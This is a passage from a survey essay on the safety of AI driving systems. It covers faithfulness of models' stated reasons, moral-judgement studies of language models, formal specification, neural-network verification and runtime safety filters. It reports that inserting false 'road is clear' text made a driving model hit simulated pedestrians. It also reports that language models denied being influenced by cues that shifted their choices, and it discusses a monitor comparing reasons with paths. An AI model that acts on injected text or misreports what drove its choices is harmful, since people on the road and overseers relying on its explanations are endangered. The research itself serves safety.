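| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 19% |

The distances are averages over the whole path, and ORION's come from a different set of scenes. Removing the text moved ORION's and AutoVLA's paths more than changing its meaning did. For Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the reason had no more effect than rewording it, but a wrong reason moved the path. So the model seems able to plan without its reason, though a wrong one can mislead it.

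Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link is weak, but blanking the cameras is a harsh comparison. Changing the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, over half the width of a typical lane. The rewritten reasons were also often false, and a careful driver should ignore a claim that plainly doesn't match the road.

A simpler test compares the direction a model states with the direction it takes. When AutoVLA's reason gave a direction, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. An example in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows why this figure may be too low. Alpamayo-1.5 stated that it would nudge left, and its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of where the car had been pointing. But the road bent to the right, and within its lane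 the car had moved 1.5 metres to the left. A test that ignores the shape of the road would count this as a contradiction.

### When the reason can cause a crash

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' reasons in the CARLA simulator, where they could also observe how the car then drove. The text from one model, ORION, usually agreed with its driving. But when they inserted one of ORION's own explanations for braking at every step, the distance it planned to travel over three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words of that explanation reduced the distance by 0.43 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. The text and the driving agreed because both responded to the same images, and the meaning of the text contributed little to that agreement.

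The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car made it travel 15 to 20 metres less in about six seconds. Nguyen and colleagues then placed an obstacle on the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The car had always stopped when it used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane.

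These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. The Alpamayo models were trained on real images, so the simulator's images may have given them weaker evidence than usual. In one real scene that Chembu and colleagues examined, contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path. The results would be consistent if the text matters most when the model can't interpret the images well, but nobody has tested this directly.

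When a driving model's actions closely follow its written reasons, those reasons help explain its behavior, but a false one can cause a crash. Loosening the link protects the car from false reasons but makes its explanations nearly worthless. One compromise would be to let the text make the car more cautious but never less, perhaps with a separate safety filter on the final decision. False text could still make the car too cautious, however. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four trials. It finished the route every time once the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate.

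Training can strengthen the link between a driving model's reasons and its actions. Alpamayo 1.5 responded three to five times as strongly to inserted text as Alpamayo R1 did, and its developers had used reinforcement learning to make its reasons and actions more consistent. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also had more training data and a stronger language model, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

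### Whether the reasons are any good

Yu and colleagues checked by hand 150 of the reasons Alpamayo 1.5 gave for its manoeuvres. A reason passed if its claims about the scene were true, the manoeuvre was safe, and the claims justified the manoeuvre. One hundred passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made unsupported claims about the scene, such as that a vehicle in the next lane was directly ahead. Reasons for staying in the lane passed in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for yielding. The model was therefore least reliable where it had to judge the road layout or other people's movements.

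Of the 100 sound reasons, 74 came with a path that carried out the stated manoeuvre, so about half of the 150 outputs had both a sound reason and a matching path. That share may be higher in everyday driving, because the sample was chosen for variety. Even a matching path does not prove that the reason caused it.

A mismatch is some evidence of danger. When the reason was sound, seven of the 26 paths that didn't match it were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. Yu and colleagues therefore built a monitor in which a second AI model compares the reason with the path and the shape of the lane. The best version caught seven of the nine unsafe paths but also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. If only one plan in 1,000 were unsafe and these rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 250 would be real. That is far too many false alarms for the monitor to trigger the brakes by itself, but it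 could help engineers choose which recordings to review.

A monitor that checks whether a model's planned path matches its stated reason cannot catch a dangerous plan that the model describes accurately. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five matched the model's stated reason.

### Knowing what matters in a scene

Chembu and colleagues tested the stronger sense of understanding more directly by asking models how changes to a scene would affect what the car does. Suppose a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian standing beside the crosswalk, and another car parked on the right. The light is "active" because removing it would change what the car does now. The pedestrian is "dormant" because they have no effect yet but would if they stepped out. The parked car is a "distractor". Their benchmark has 7,285 questions of this kind, such as whether the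 car would still have gone if the light had been red.

Guessing would get 45.8% of the answers right. The best of 13 models, a general-purpose one called Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6%, and the best driving model got 69.3%. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model built on Cosmos-Reason-2, got only 36.9%. This below-chance score partly reflects trouble with the format, since the test counted unreadable answers as wrong and a model trained to write one kind of sentence may answer other questions badly. But it also means that a model can lose the ability to answer such questions while learning to drive.

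On average, the models did worst on dormant objects, with 48.5% correct. This is worrying because good drivers slow down for things that do not yet matter, like the children near the school in Santa Monica. Other AI models graded the explanations from 0 to 2, and the lowest average was 0.54, for recognising what would make something matter.

The benchmark also asked the models to plan a path for a scene with a change described in words. UniDrive-VLA's average error rose from 0.68 metres on the real scene to 2.90 metres on changed scenes. Across the models, the share of questions answered correctly had almost no correlation with path error on the real scenes (−0.1). This correlation comes from only 13 models of different designs, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. The models also read about changes such as a red light instead of seeing them, which is a very different task.

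Manalu and colleagues instead erased objects that a model had named in its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera frames and ran the model again. The new reasons consistently left out the erased object, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new reason.

### Ranking harms as people do

A model could represent what affects its path without representing that hitting a child is worse than scraping a gate. Most tests of this use general-purpose language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each, in which a car must hit one group or another. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto measured how much each factor changed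 a model's choices, then calculated the distance D between these nine numbers and those from a worldwide survey of people.

Larger models came closer to the human answers, roughly according to

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the model's size. A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%, so halving it would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the smaller ones. It isn't clear that a car should match the survey, though, since the nine factors include social status and physical fitness. The dilemmas also state for certain who will die, whereas a planner has to weigh small probabilities.

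These judgements can change for poor reasons. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two groups to save from death, and added short cues such as a remark that the user would prefer to save one group. The cues shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average. Sometimes a cue had the opposite of its intended effect. When the researchers asked about those cases afterwards, 78% of the time the models identified the cue but said it had not affected them. Like a driving model's written explanation, these answers were a poor guide to what had caused the choice.

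*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in everyday disputes posted online. Small changes to the text reversed 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than asking the same question twice, but telling the same story from another point of view reversed 24.3%. Wording could also affect a driving model, which receives instructions and may hear a passenger mention being late. In an overtaking test also called *CARE-Drive* (separate from the training reward of that name), time pressure made a model less likely to overtake, whereas it makes human drivers more willing to take risks. Differing from people may be safer in this case. Writing human reasons into the model's instructions brought its decisions closer to those that experts preferred.

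Cars also have to judge from images, which seems to be harder. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models were less influenced by the number of lives at stake when a dilemma was presented as a picture instead of text. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rated how acceptable actions would be in a pictured scene. Even when the average ratings of two actions differed by at least one point out of five, models ranked them in the same order as people only 53% to 62% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%.

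Most of the models tested by Takemoto and by Blandfort and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may answer more consistently. But a good answer to a written dilemma is weak evidence of how a model would drive. A driving system would have to recognise the same stakes through its cameras within a fraction of a second and choose its path based on them.

### Scoring a path against several people's reasons

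Testers can also ignore what the model writes and ask whether its path suits the people it affects. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose a score for this. With one reason per person, it is

score = B × Σ wᵢFᵢ

Fᵢ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the path satisfies person i's reason, averaged over the length of the plan, and wᵢ is that person's weight. B is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 if any weight is zero.

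In one example, a car is stuck behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a road where a solid centre line forbids overtaking and nothing is coming the other way. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scores highest and staying behind the cyclist scores lowest.

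This odd result follows from Suryana and colleagues' formulas. Each metre over the line, or inside the cyclist's preferred distance, multiplies that person's score at that moment by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. Each second of following beyond what someone tolerates does the same. In an invented example, a plan lasts 10 seconds, the cyclist wants 5 metres of space, and the cyclist and driver each tolerate 5 seconds of following. Passing takes 2 seconds, and the car has to cross the line by as much as the gap it leaves.

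| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the cyclist while passing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.958 |
| Pass with a 1-metre gap | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.951 |
| Pass with a 2-metre gap | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.948 |
| Follow 4 metres behind | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.828 |

Hitting the cyclist gets the best score because the contact is brief and the car never leaves its lane. The method is meant to judge paths from a planner that would normally have already rejected a collision. But because the score is an average, it also makes a frighteningly close pass look acceptable, so it needs a separate limit on danger, as human ratings do.

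The factor B multiplies every path's score by the same amount, so for any given weights it cannot change which path ranks first. But changing the weights can. The wide pass ranks first if the cyclist's weight is high enough, and staying behind ranks first if the policymaker's is. Suryana and colleagues recognise that equal weights are a simplification and leave open how to choose better ones.

In interviews for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), 18 specialists discussed a similar cyclist case. They consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. Their answers suggest something closer to a ranking than to a weighted sum. A ranking would rule out the close pass first, and only then weigh the driver's delay against crossing the solid line.

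The method can still show whose reasons a path neglects. Researchers could also use it to test understanding by changing one reason at a time. For instance, if the cyclist begins to wobble, a good path should leave more room, whatever the model writes.

### Shared values or limited risk

Many people hope for a system with a general sense of harm, because no list of rules will ever be complete. If software had a good driver's concern for people and knowledge of what hurts them, it should stop at a flooded road without a rule about floods, and behave acceptably in other situations its designers never imagined.

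van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, describe this hope and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. Their subject is robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, but they also mention self-driving cars. Designers could try to build a machine that is itself a moral agent, but this might require something like consciousness, and the machine might not end up with our values anyway. Or they could give it a set of values to follow. Then someone has to decide who chooses the values and which ones to include, people's values will change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode all the exceptions.

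They conclude that some misaligned behaviour will always remain, and that making a system as aligned as possible does not make what remains acceptable. They compare this with building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer limits the height of the equipment and puts something soft underneath. For a robot, they propose three conditions on the remaining risk:

- It is limited, taking into account how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed and whether the harm can be undone.
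- It is justified to the public, including the people who bear it.
- The judgement that it is acceptable stays open to revision as conditions change.

The argument that full alignment is impossible is more convincing for some driving decisions than for others. People disagree about how closely a car may pass a cyclist. But hardly anyone thinks a car should pass a stopped school bus or drive into deep water, so in those cases the difficulty is getting the software to act on values that nearly everyone shares. The software can still get better at this, even if it can never be perfect.

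The three conditions help explain why a good average crash record did not settle the argument over closed freeway lanes. The possible harm to a worker was severe and irreversible, and workers bore the risk while passengers got the benefit. The judgement also stayed open to revision, because Waymo can get the state's ban lifted with better evidence. But the conditions do not specify how small the risk must be, so people who disagree about that could all accept the framework.

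Limiting risk does not remove the need for a sense of harm either. Waymo could keep its cars off roads that were likely to flood only because it knew about flooding. A map restriction can miss a hazard that nobody has thought of as easily as a rule can. General limits, such as a lower speed wherever the system is uncertain, help with unknown hazards only if the system can tell when it is uncertain. The two positions seem more compatible than they first appear, because a better sense of harm would prevent some of the errors nobody listed and external limits would reduce the damage from the rest.

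### How far a car resembles an animal

van Lier and colleagues support their proposal with a comparison to animals. People live with dogs and horses that do not share human values and sometimes behave unexpectedly. This works because an animal's body, its past behaviour and its surroundings all restrict what it is likely to do. People learn these restrictions, and adjust their own behaviour or the animal's surroundings to avoid getting hurt. A robot, on this view, does not have to reason like a person as long as people can anticipate roughly how it may go wrong.

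Some of this also applies to cars. A car cannot climb stairs, it needs a certain distance to stop, and a company can confine it to streets where it has a good record. Keeping a robotaxi off freeways until it can recognise a closed lane is similar to keeping a horse off freeways.

The comparison with animals also fails at high speed. Someone who sees a nervous horse can usually step back, but a car that enters a closed lane at 65 mph, 50 metres from a road worker, reaches the worker in 1.7 seconds. The worker also has little reason to expect this, because a robotaxi that is about to misread the cones may look the same as one that has read them correctly, whereas a growling dog gives a warning. Since the car looks and mostly drives like any other, people will expect it to make ordinary human mistakes. Van Lier and colleagues warn that a machine's appearance can create false expectations about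 what it can do.

Experience with animals also stays useful for a long time, because dogs do not all change their behavior at once. A software release can change how a whole fleet drives within days, as happened before Waymo's cars began passing school buses. People in Austin who relied on what they had seen the cars do in August would then have predicted poorly what the cars would do in late September.

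Most people who encounter a robotaxi are unfamiliar with it and never agreed to take part in a trial. A dog's owner can learn its habits, and the law can hold the owner responsible for controlling it. Asking pedestrians and road workers to learn the habits of each company's software would put the burden on those with the most to lose, which is hard to reconcile with the condition that the risk be justified to them. The comparison with dogs strongly supports restricting where and how fast the cars drive, but it gives little reason to expect everyone else to adapt.

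## Checking the specification and proving that a network meets it

If it is unfair to expect pedestrians and road workers to learn a car's habits, the company has to show in advance that the car will behave acceptably. This takes two checks that are easy to confuse. Validation checks that the specification, the precise statement of what the car must and must not do, describes what people want. Verification checks that the car meets the specification.

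A car can pass verification even though its specification is wrong. Suppose a company writes the rule "when a school bus has its stop arm out, stop at some point in the next 30 seconds". A car that drives past the bus and stops at a red light 20 seconds later obeys this rule. A correct proof that the car always obeys the rule would therefore not show that the car is safe for children near the bus.

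### Whether people can read formal rules

Validation depends on someone understanding the specification. Researchers often recommend writing rules in temporal logic, claiming that people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but the papers' own authors.

A test with 62 adults used signal temporal logic and a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into any red players, who never moved. In each of 30 cases, participants saw a starting position and a formula, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could obey the formula. They earned a bonus for each correct answer.

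On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, while random guessing would get about 33%. Rewriting the formula in indented English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main problem.

Participants were usually right when a formula guaranteed a win but usually wrong when it allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find a plan that wins, instead of searching for one that loses. Someone who reads the school-bus rule this way will picture a car stopping behind the bus and approve the rule.

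Participants who knew more about formal methods, the field of mathematical specification and proof, tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 who knew the most were as confident when wrong as when right, so a company cannot treat an expert's confidence as a sign that a rule is sound.

The 45% figure may not apply to engineers who review a driving system. They would know the system well and have more at stake than a small bonus, but many of their formulas would be longer than the 17 to 49 symbols in the game. The bias towards approval is better supported, because Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier study of students and researchers who already knew temporal logic, although those participants scored higher overall.

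Siu and colleagues propose showing people example plans alongside a formula, or asking them to pick the right formula from several instead of judging a single one. They have not tested either idea, but the first seems promising because software can search for the worst behaviour that a formula allows. For the school-bus rule, the search could find a plan in which the car drives past the bus, which people could reject without training in logic.

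### Translating the law into logic

Another option is to leave the rules in plain language and have software translate them into formulas. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this using linear temporal logic. This logic has the same two operators, G ("at every moment") and F ("at some moment"), but applies them to statements that are either true or false, such as "the car is stopped", instead of to measurements.

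The tool has two language models each write a formula at two randomness settings, giving four candidates. It converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts or rejects a sequence of events, and uses the automata to find sequences on which the candidates disagree. A language model judges whether each sequence fits the original text, and the models revise their formulas based on these judgments. The process repeats until enough of the candidates nearly agree. The tool relies on the fact that judging one sequence is easier than writing a whole formula, which is also the reason for showing examples to people.

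The table gives the percentage of formulas that were equivalent to the correct ones. AdaRule, another 2026 tool, learns translation guidelines from examples. The last column shows the results for a single language model given five worked examples in its instructions.

| Sentences | NeuroStar | AdaRule | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 87.8 | 77.6 | 86.2 |
| The same, with ambiguous ones removed or reworded | 96.4 | 88.1 | 93.4 |
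| Synthetic sentences | 75.8 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
| The same, with ambiguous ones removed | 100 | 81.6 | 97.4 |

Dealing with the ambiguous sentences made much more difference than switching from the single model to NeuroStar. One was an instruction for a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there, which leaves unclear whether the robot may visit the second place before the first. Only the person who gave the instruction can settle that, so a tool that picks one meaning may pick the wrong one.

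Driving law is also much harder to translate than these robot instructions. The instructions average 9 words, while sections of Virginia's driving code average 273. The four candidates initially agreed on 87% of the instructions but on only 25% of 108 sections of the code. After revision, the process converged for 107 sections. Nobody had correct formulas to compare these with, so for each formula, human reviewers looked at one sequence of events that broke it and judged whether the sequence also broke the law. One formula was always true, so no sequence could break it. For the other 106, the sequence also broke the law in 89 cases (84%).

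Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a correct formula must pass this test but an incorrect one may pass it too. The test can expose a formula that is too strict, because violating it may be legal, but it can easily miss one that is too lenient, because everything that formula forbids may be illegal. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment tended to miss the same kind of mistake.

One formula that Saha and colleagues present as a success seems to be too lenient. Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle that has its siren and lights on, and to stay there until it has passed. Leaving out the exception for police directions, the formula is roughly

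G (emergency vehicle approaching → F (pulled over, and staying there until it has passed))

F only requires the car to pull over at some moment before the drive ends, although Saha and colleagues write that it captures the duty to pull over as quickly as conditions permit. A car could hold up an ambulance for a mile, stop at the kerb ten minutes later to let its passenger out, and still satisfy the formula. It would not have to stay there, because the ambulance would already be gone. A time limit on pulling over would fix this.

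Even a perfect translation can express only what its vocabulary covers. For the Virginia code, a language model compiled 352 basic statements from which the tool could build formulas. The section on aggressive driving lists offences such as speeding and following too closely, but the tool reduced it to "never drive aggressively" because the vocabulary included a statement for aggressive driving as a whole. The translation often dropped limits in feet or miles per hour because no basic statement expressed them. The car also needs a way to tell whether each statement is true, for example whether a school bus is letting children off.

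### Pushing bounds through a network

Once engineers have a specification, they can test the network against it, but each test covers only one input. A proof can cover infinitely many. Suppose one unit in a network calculates

braking = max(0, 2x − y) − 1

where x rises with the speed at which the car is approaching an obstacle and y rises with the distance to it. The car brakes if the result is above zero. The "max" step, which turns negative numbers into zero, is a standard building block of neural networks.

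To find out whether the car always brakes when x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and y is between 0.4 and 0.6, a verifier follows these ranges through the calculation:

1. 2x is between 1.8 and 2.2.
2. 2x − y is between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8.
3. The max step changes nothing, because all these values are positive.
4. Subtracting 1 gives braking between 0.2 and 0.8.

The result is always above zero, so the car always brakes. In a full network, the verifier does this for every unit, layer by layer.

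The ranges can become too wide to prove anything. Suppose the next layer takes the braking value b and subtracts half of it. The true result is b/2, which is between 0.1 and 0.4. But a verifier that keeps only the ranges treats b and its half as unrelated, so it subtracts the largest possible half (0.4) from the smallest possible b (0.2). It gets −0.2 and cannot rule out that the car fails to brake. If it splits the range of b at 0.35 and 0.5 and checks each part separately, the lowest results are 0.025, 0.1 and 0.1. All three are positive, so the proof succeeds.

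Better verifiers track how each value depends on the inputs, so they would find b/2 directly. But they still have to split or approximate when the input to a unit's max step could be either negative or positive, because the step behaves differently in the two cases. Each such unit can double the number of cases, so ten units can give 1,024 cases and 300 can give about 10^90. Verifiers can often rule out many cases at once, but Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, point out that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

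### What the verification competitions cover

Two yearly competitions give an idea of the networks that verification researchers work on. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition for networks in isolation, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the one for networks that control a moving system. The table lists some of the tasks the organisers set, whether or not any tool solved them.

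| Task | Network | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft which way to turn | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ten properties of the advice |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Small changes to the pixels do not change the answer |
| Detecting objects in a 52 × 52 pixel image | A cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 | At least one box still identifies the same object after small changes |
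| Classifying photographs | 138 million parameters | Small changes to one, several or all pixels do not change the answer |
| Adaptive cruise control | Five layers of 20 units | The car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds |

In the 2025 competition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Verifiers can have bugs, so one set of tasks consisted entirely of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. A tool that "proves" one of these properties almost certainly has a bug.

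The largest network in the table is small compared with the language models in some driving systems. Qwen3-8B, which researchers have tried for driving decisions, has about 8 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many. The vision transformers in the 2025 competition, which use the same basic design as language models, were even smaller than the largest network in the table. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make them easier to verify.

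Feedback between the car and the road makes the problem harder. When a car brakes, its speed and distance change, and the new values become the network's next inputs. The cruise-control network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so a proof covering 5 seconds has to follow the ranges through 50 decisions. If loose bounds made a range 10% wider at each decision, it would end up 117 times as wide.

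In that task, a car travelling at about 30 m/s is 79 to 100 metres behind another car when the front car starts to slow down. The network has to keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance its car covers in 1.4 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that a tool called CORA took about three seconds to prove that the network does this for every starting speed and position in the given ranges. The proof is much stronger evidence than a set of successful simulations, but it covers only two cars in a line, with the front car braking gently.

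The verification tool CORA could not verify a spacecraft-docking controller with two layers of 256 units. The simulated runs looked stable, but the range of possible positions CORA calculated grew too large to prove anything. Training a network on ranges of inputs instead of single points can make it faster to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a small robot's navigation network trained on single points, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on ranges.

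### No formula for a pedestrian

Engineers also have no formal way to state some requirements, a deeper problem that more computing power would not solve. The inputs in the cruise-control task are speeds and distances, so engineers can write a formula for "too close". A camera image is a grid of brightness values, and no known formula picks out the grids that show a pedestrian. If engineers had one, they could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

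Researchers partly get around this by starting from examples. In the traffic-sign task, the verifier takes a photograph of a known sign and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for any change that keeps each pixel within a small limit of its original value. This proof helps against sensor noise and some deliberate tampering, but it covers only near-copies of that photograph. If a pedestrian in a dark coat takes one step in front of a pale wall, many pixels change from pale to dark or from dark to pale, so a proof about one image may not cover the image taken a moment later.

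Another task in the 2025 competition uses a network that draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier tries to prove that the estimate is close to the chosen distance. This replaces thousands of pixels with five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. But the proof covers only scenes that the first network can draw, so if that network never draws a vehicle lying on its side, the proof does not cover that case.

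Other researchers assume that perception is correct. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) check manoeuvres such as overtaking on a grid where each vehicle already has a name and a position. This can reveal a mistake in a highway plan, but not a vehicle that is missing from the grid, so any conclusion about a real road holds only if the car has detected everything relevant.

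Some rules need no definition of a pedestrian. For example, a rule could forbid a car to drive into any space that its lidar shows to be occupied, whatever is there. Such a rule might have helped in Tempe, where the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, though the rule would still have needed to allow for her moving into the car's path. It is of little use for a stop arm or a police officer's hand signal, which matter for their meaning rather than as obstacles.

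### Checking each plan on the road

Engineers do not have to prove anything about a large network if a smaller program can check each of its plans before the car carries it out. Waymo's separate layer for checking trajectories does this. One way to check plans is reachability analysis, which calculates the car's reachable set, meaning every position and speed it could have at each moment in the near future.

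Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can speed up or brake at up to 6 m/s², and has a stopped truck 8 metres ahead. After one second the car could have moved between 7 and 13 metres, and the truck rules out everything beyond 8. Some safe positions remain, so checking only one second ahead would reveal no problem. But even with full braking the car reaches the truck after 1.3 seconds. The set of safe positions is then empty, which proves that the car could not have avoided the crash. If the truck were 9 metres ahead, the car could stop after 8.3 metres and the set would never become empty.

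*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachable sets to check driving decisions made by a language model. The model receives a written description of the road and traffic and ranks three actions, such as slowing down in the current lane. The program then converts each action into temporal logic and calculates its reachable set, which is where the car could go while carrying out the action and staying clear of other road users. It chooses the highest-ranked action whose set does not become empty within the planning period. If none qualifies, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a standstill.

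In one test on a German city street, the user had told the model to drive faster. The model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane and its second was to move there at a steady speed, but the check found no collision-free way to do either. The third choice, to slow down and stay in the lane, passed the collision check but failed when Lin and colleagues added rules on following distance, speed and needless braking, so the fail-safe plan stopped the car.

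The strength of the check depends on how the program predicts other vehicles' movements. It can consider only the most likely path for each vehicle, or every path the vehicle could take within assumed limits. Lin and colleagues compared these two options and DiLu, an earlier system that also uses a language model, in a highway simulation. The comparison covered three levels of traffic, with 30 runs at each.

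| System | Runs without a collision | Time in fail-safe mode | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% to 93% | – | 95 to 117 m |
| SanDRA, most likely paths | 73% to 83% | 7% | 94 to 114 m |
| SanDRA, most likely paths and traffic rules | 97% to 100% | 25% to 26% | 68 to 84 m |
| SanDRA, all assumed paths | 100% | 4% to 8% | 86 to 114 m |
| SanDRA, all assumed paths and traffic rules | 100% | 26% to 27% | 70 to 86 m |

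Considering all assumed paths prevented every collision and shortened the distance only slightly. Adding the traffic rules put the car in fail-safe mode about a quarter of the time, partly because most simulations began with the cars too close together.

The guarantee comes mainly from the fail-safe plan. Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so the program uses slightly larger ones. An empty set therefore proves that an action is unsafe, but a set that is not empty does not quite prove that it is safe. The fail-safe plan is a specific trajectory that the program keeps ready, and it rules out collisions whatever the language model proposes, on three assumptions:

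- The car knows where everyone around it is.
- Other road users stay within the assumed limits, which include obeying certain traffic rules.
- The mathematical model of the car's motion covers everything the real car might do.

The language model adds nothing to this guarantee. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer on average, and the safety check took 0.03 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 78 metres in 5.6 seconds. Checking all 12 possible actions took less time than waiting for the model. The model's role is to choose among the safe actions, where what it has learned about how people drive may be useful.

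### When a language model defines what is safe

A language model can also define what counts as safe. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses one to turn a user's instructions into a safe set, such as the positions in which a car is properly in its lane. A controller then limits each steering and speed command so that the car is likely to stay in that set.

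Let p be the probability that the car stays in the safe set over the coming period, and let ε be the risk that the user accepts. With time steps of length 1, each command must satisfy

expected next p ≥ p − a(p − (1 − ε))

where a is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how quickly the car may use up its safety margin. Suppose ε is 0.01, a is 0.5 and p is 0.998. The next command may lower the expected value of p to 0.994, but no further. Once p is down to 0.99, the command may not lower it at all. Wang and colleagues prove that if p starts above 1 − ε and every command satisfies the condition, the expected value of p never falls below 1 − ε.

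The proof assumes an accurate model of the car's motion and a realistic estimate of the uncertainty about conditions such as how slippery the road is. It also assumes that at every step at least one command satisfies the condition. Even then, the guarantee applies only to an average, so a few drives could be much more dangerous than the rest.

The proof also applies only to the safe set that the language model wrote. If the model makes the lane half a metre too wide, the controller will keep the car within the wrong limits. Wang and colleagues let the model revise the set between runs, using data from earlier ones. In simulated lane keeping on slippery roads, the revisions corrected mistaken information from the user. This is a reasonable way to estimate a road's grip, but a poor way to discover that a rule wrongly allows cars to pass stopped school buses, because the car would have to drive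 under that rule first.

### Critical needs as hard constraints

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes a framework for AI systems in general that separates people's values from their critical needs. The values go into the objective, which the system tries to maximise. Critical needs, whose violation could do unacceptable and often irreparable damage, become constraints that the system must always satisfy. A safety filter checks each action the system proposes and, if the action could lead to a violation later, changes it only as much as needed to prevent the violation.

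For driving, this would avoid a weakness of many reward functions and rating scales, in which enough progress or comfort can make up for hurting someone. But it is a plan for research, and any guarantee would hold only if the constraints capture what people need, the filter's model covers what people might do, and the system starts in a situation where it can still avoid harm. Constraints can also conflict, as when a car can avoid a fallen pedestrian only by hitting another car, and designers must then again rank or weigh harms.

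Bajcsy and Fisac argue that safety should hold for any conceivable human behaviour. Taken literally, this would make city driving extremely slow. Suppose a pedestrian standing one metre from the car's path could step into it at 2 m/s, which takes half a second, and the car can brake at 7 m/s² with no delay. At speed v, the car needs v²/14 metres to stop and covers v/2 metres in half a second. It can be sure of either stopping in time or passing before the pedestrian reaches its path only if v²/14 is no more than v/2, which limits it to 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. If the pedestrian might run at 4 m/s, the limit falls to about 13 km/h.

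Bajcsy and Fisac recognise that worst-case assumptions often make systems too cautious, and they call for better models of what people are likely to do. Someone must still choose how unlikely an action has to be before the car may ignore it, as with the assumed braking in Mobileye's rules, so the constraint is less absolute than it looks.

These checks are most useful when a car perceives the scene correctly but has the wrong priorities, as Waymo's cars did at stopped school buses. They would have helped less at the closed freeway ramps in Phoenix. The cars failed to recognise those ramps, and a check that relied on the same perception would have approved their plans.

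## Acceptable crash rates and the evidence they need

No set of rules, training scores or checks will prevent every collision, so regulators have to decide how much harm to tolerate from automated cars and what evidence would show that a company's cars stay below that level.

### What laws and standards require

The simplest standard is that automated cars should do less harm overall than human drivers. This is known as positive risk balance, and *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces it to a 2017 report by a German ethics commission. The comparison can include all human drivers, even those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

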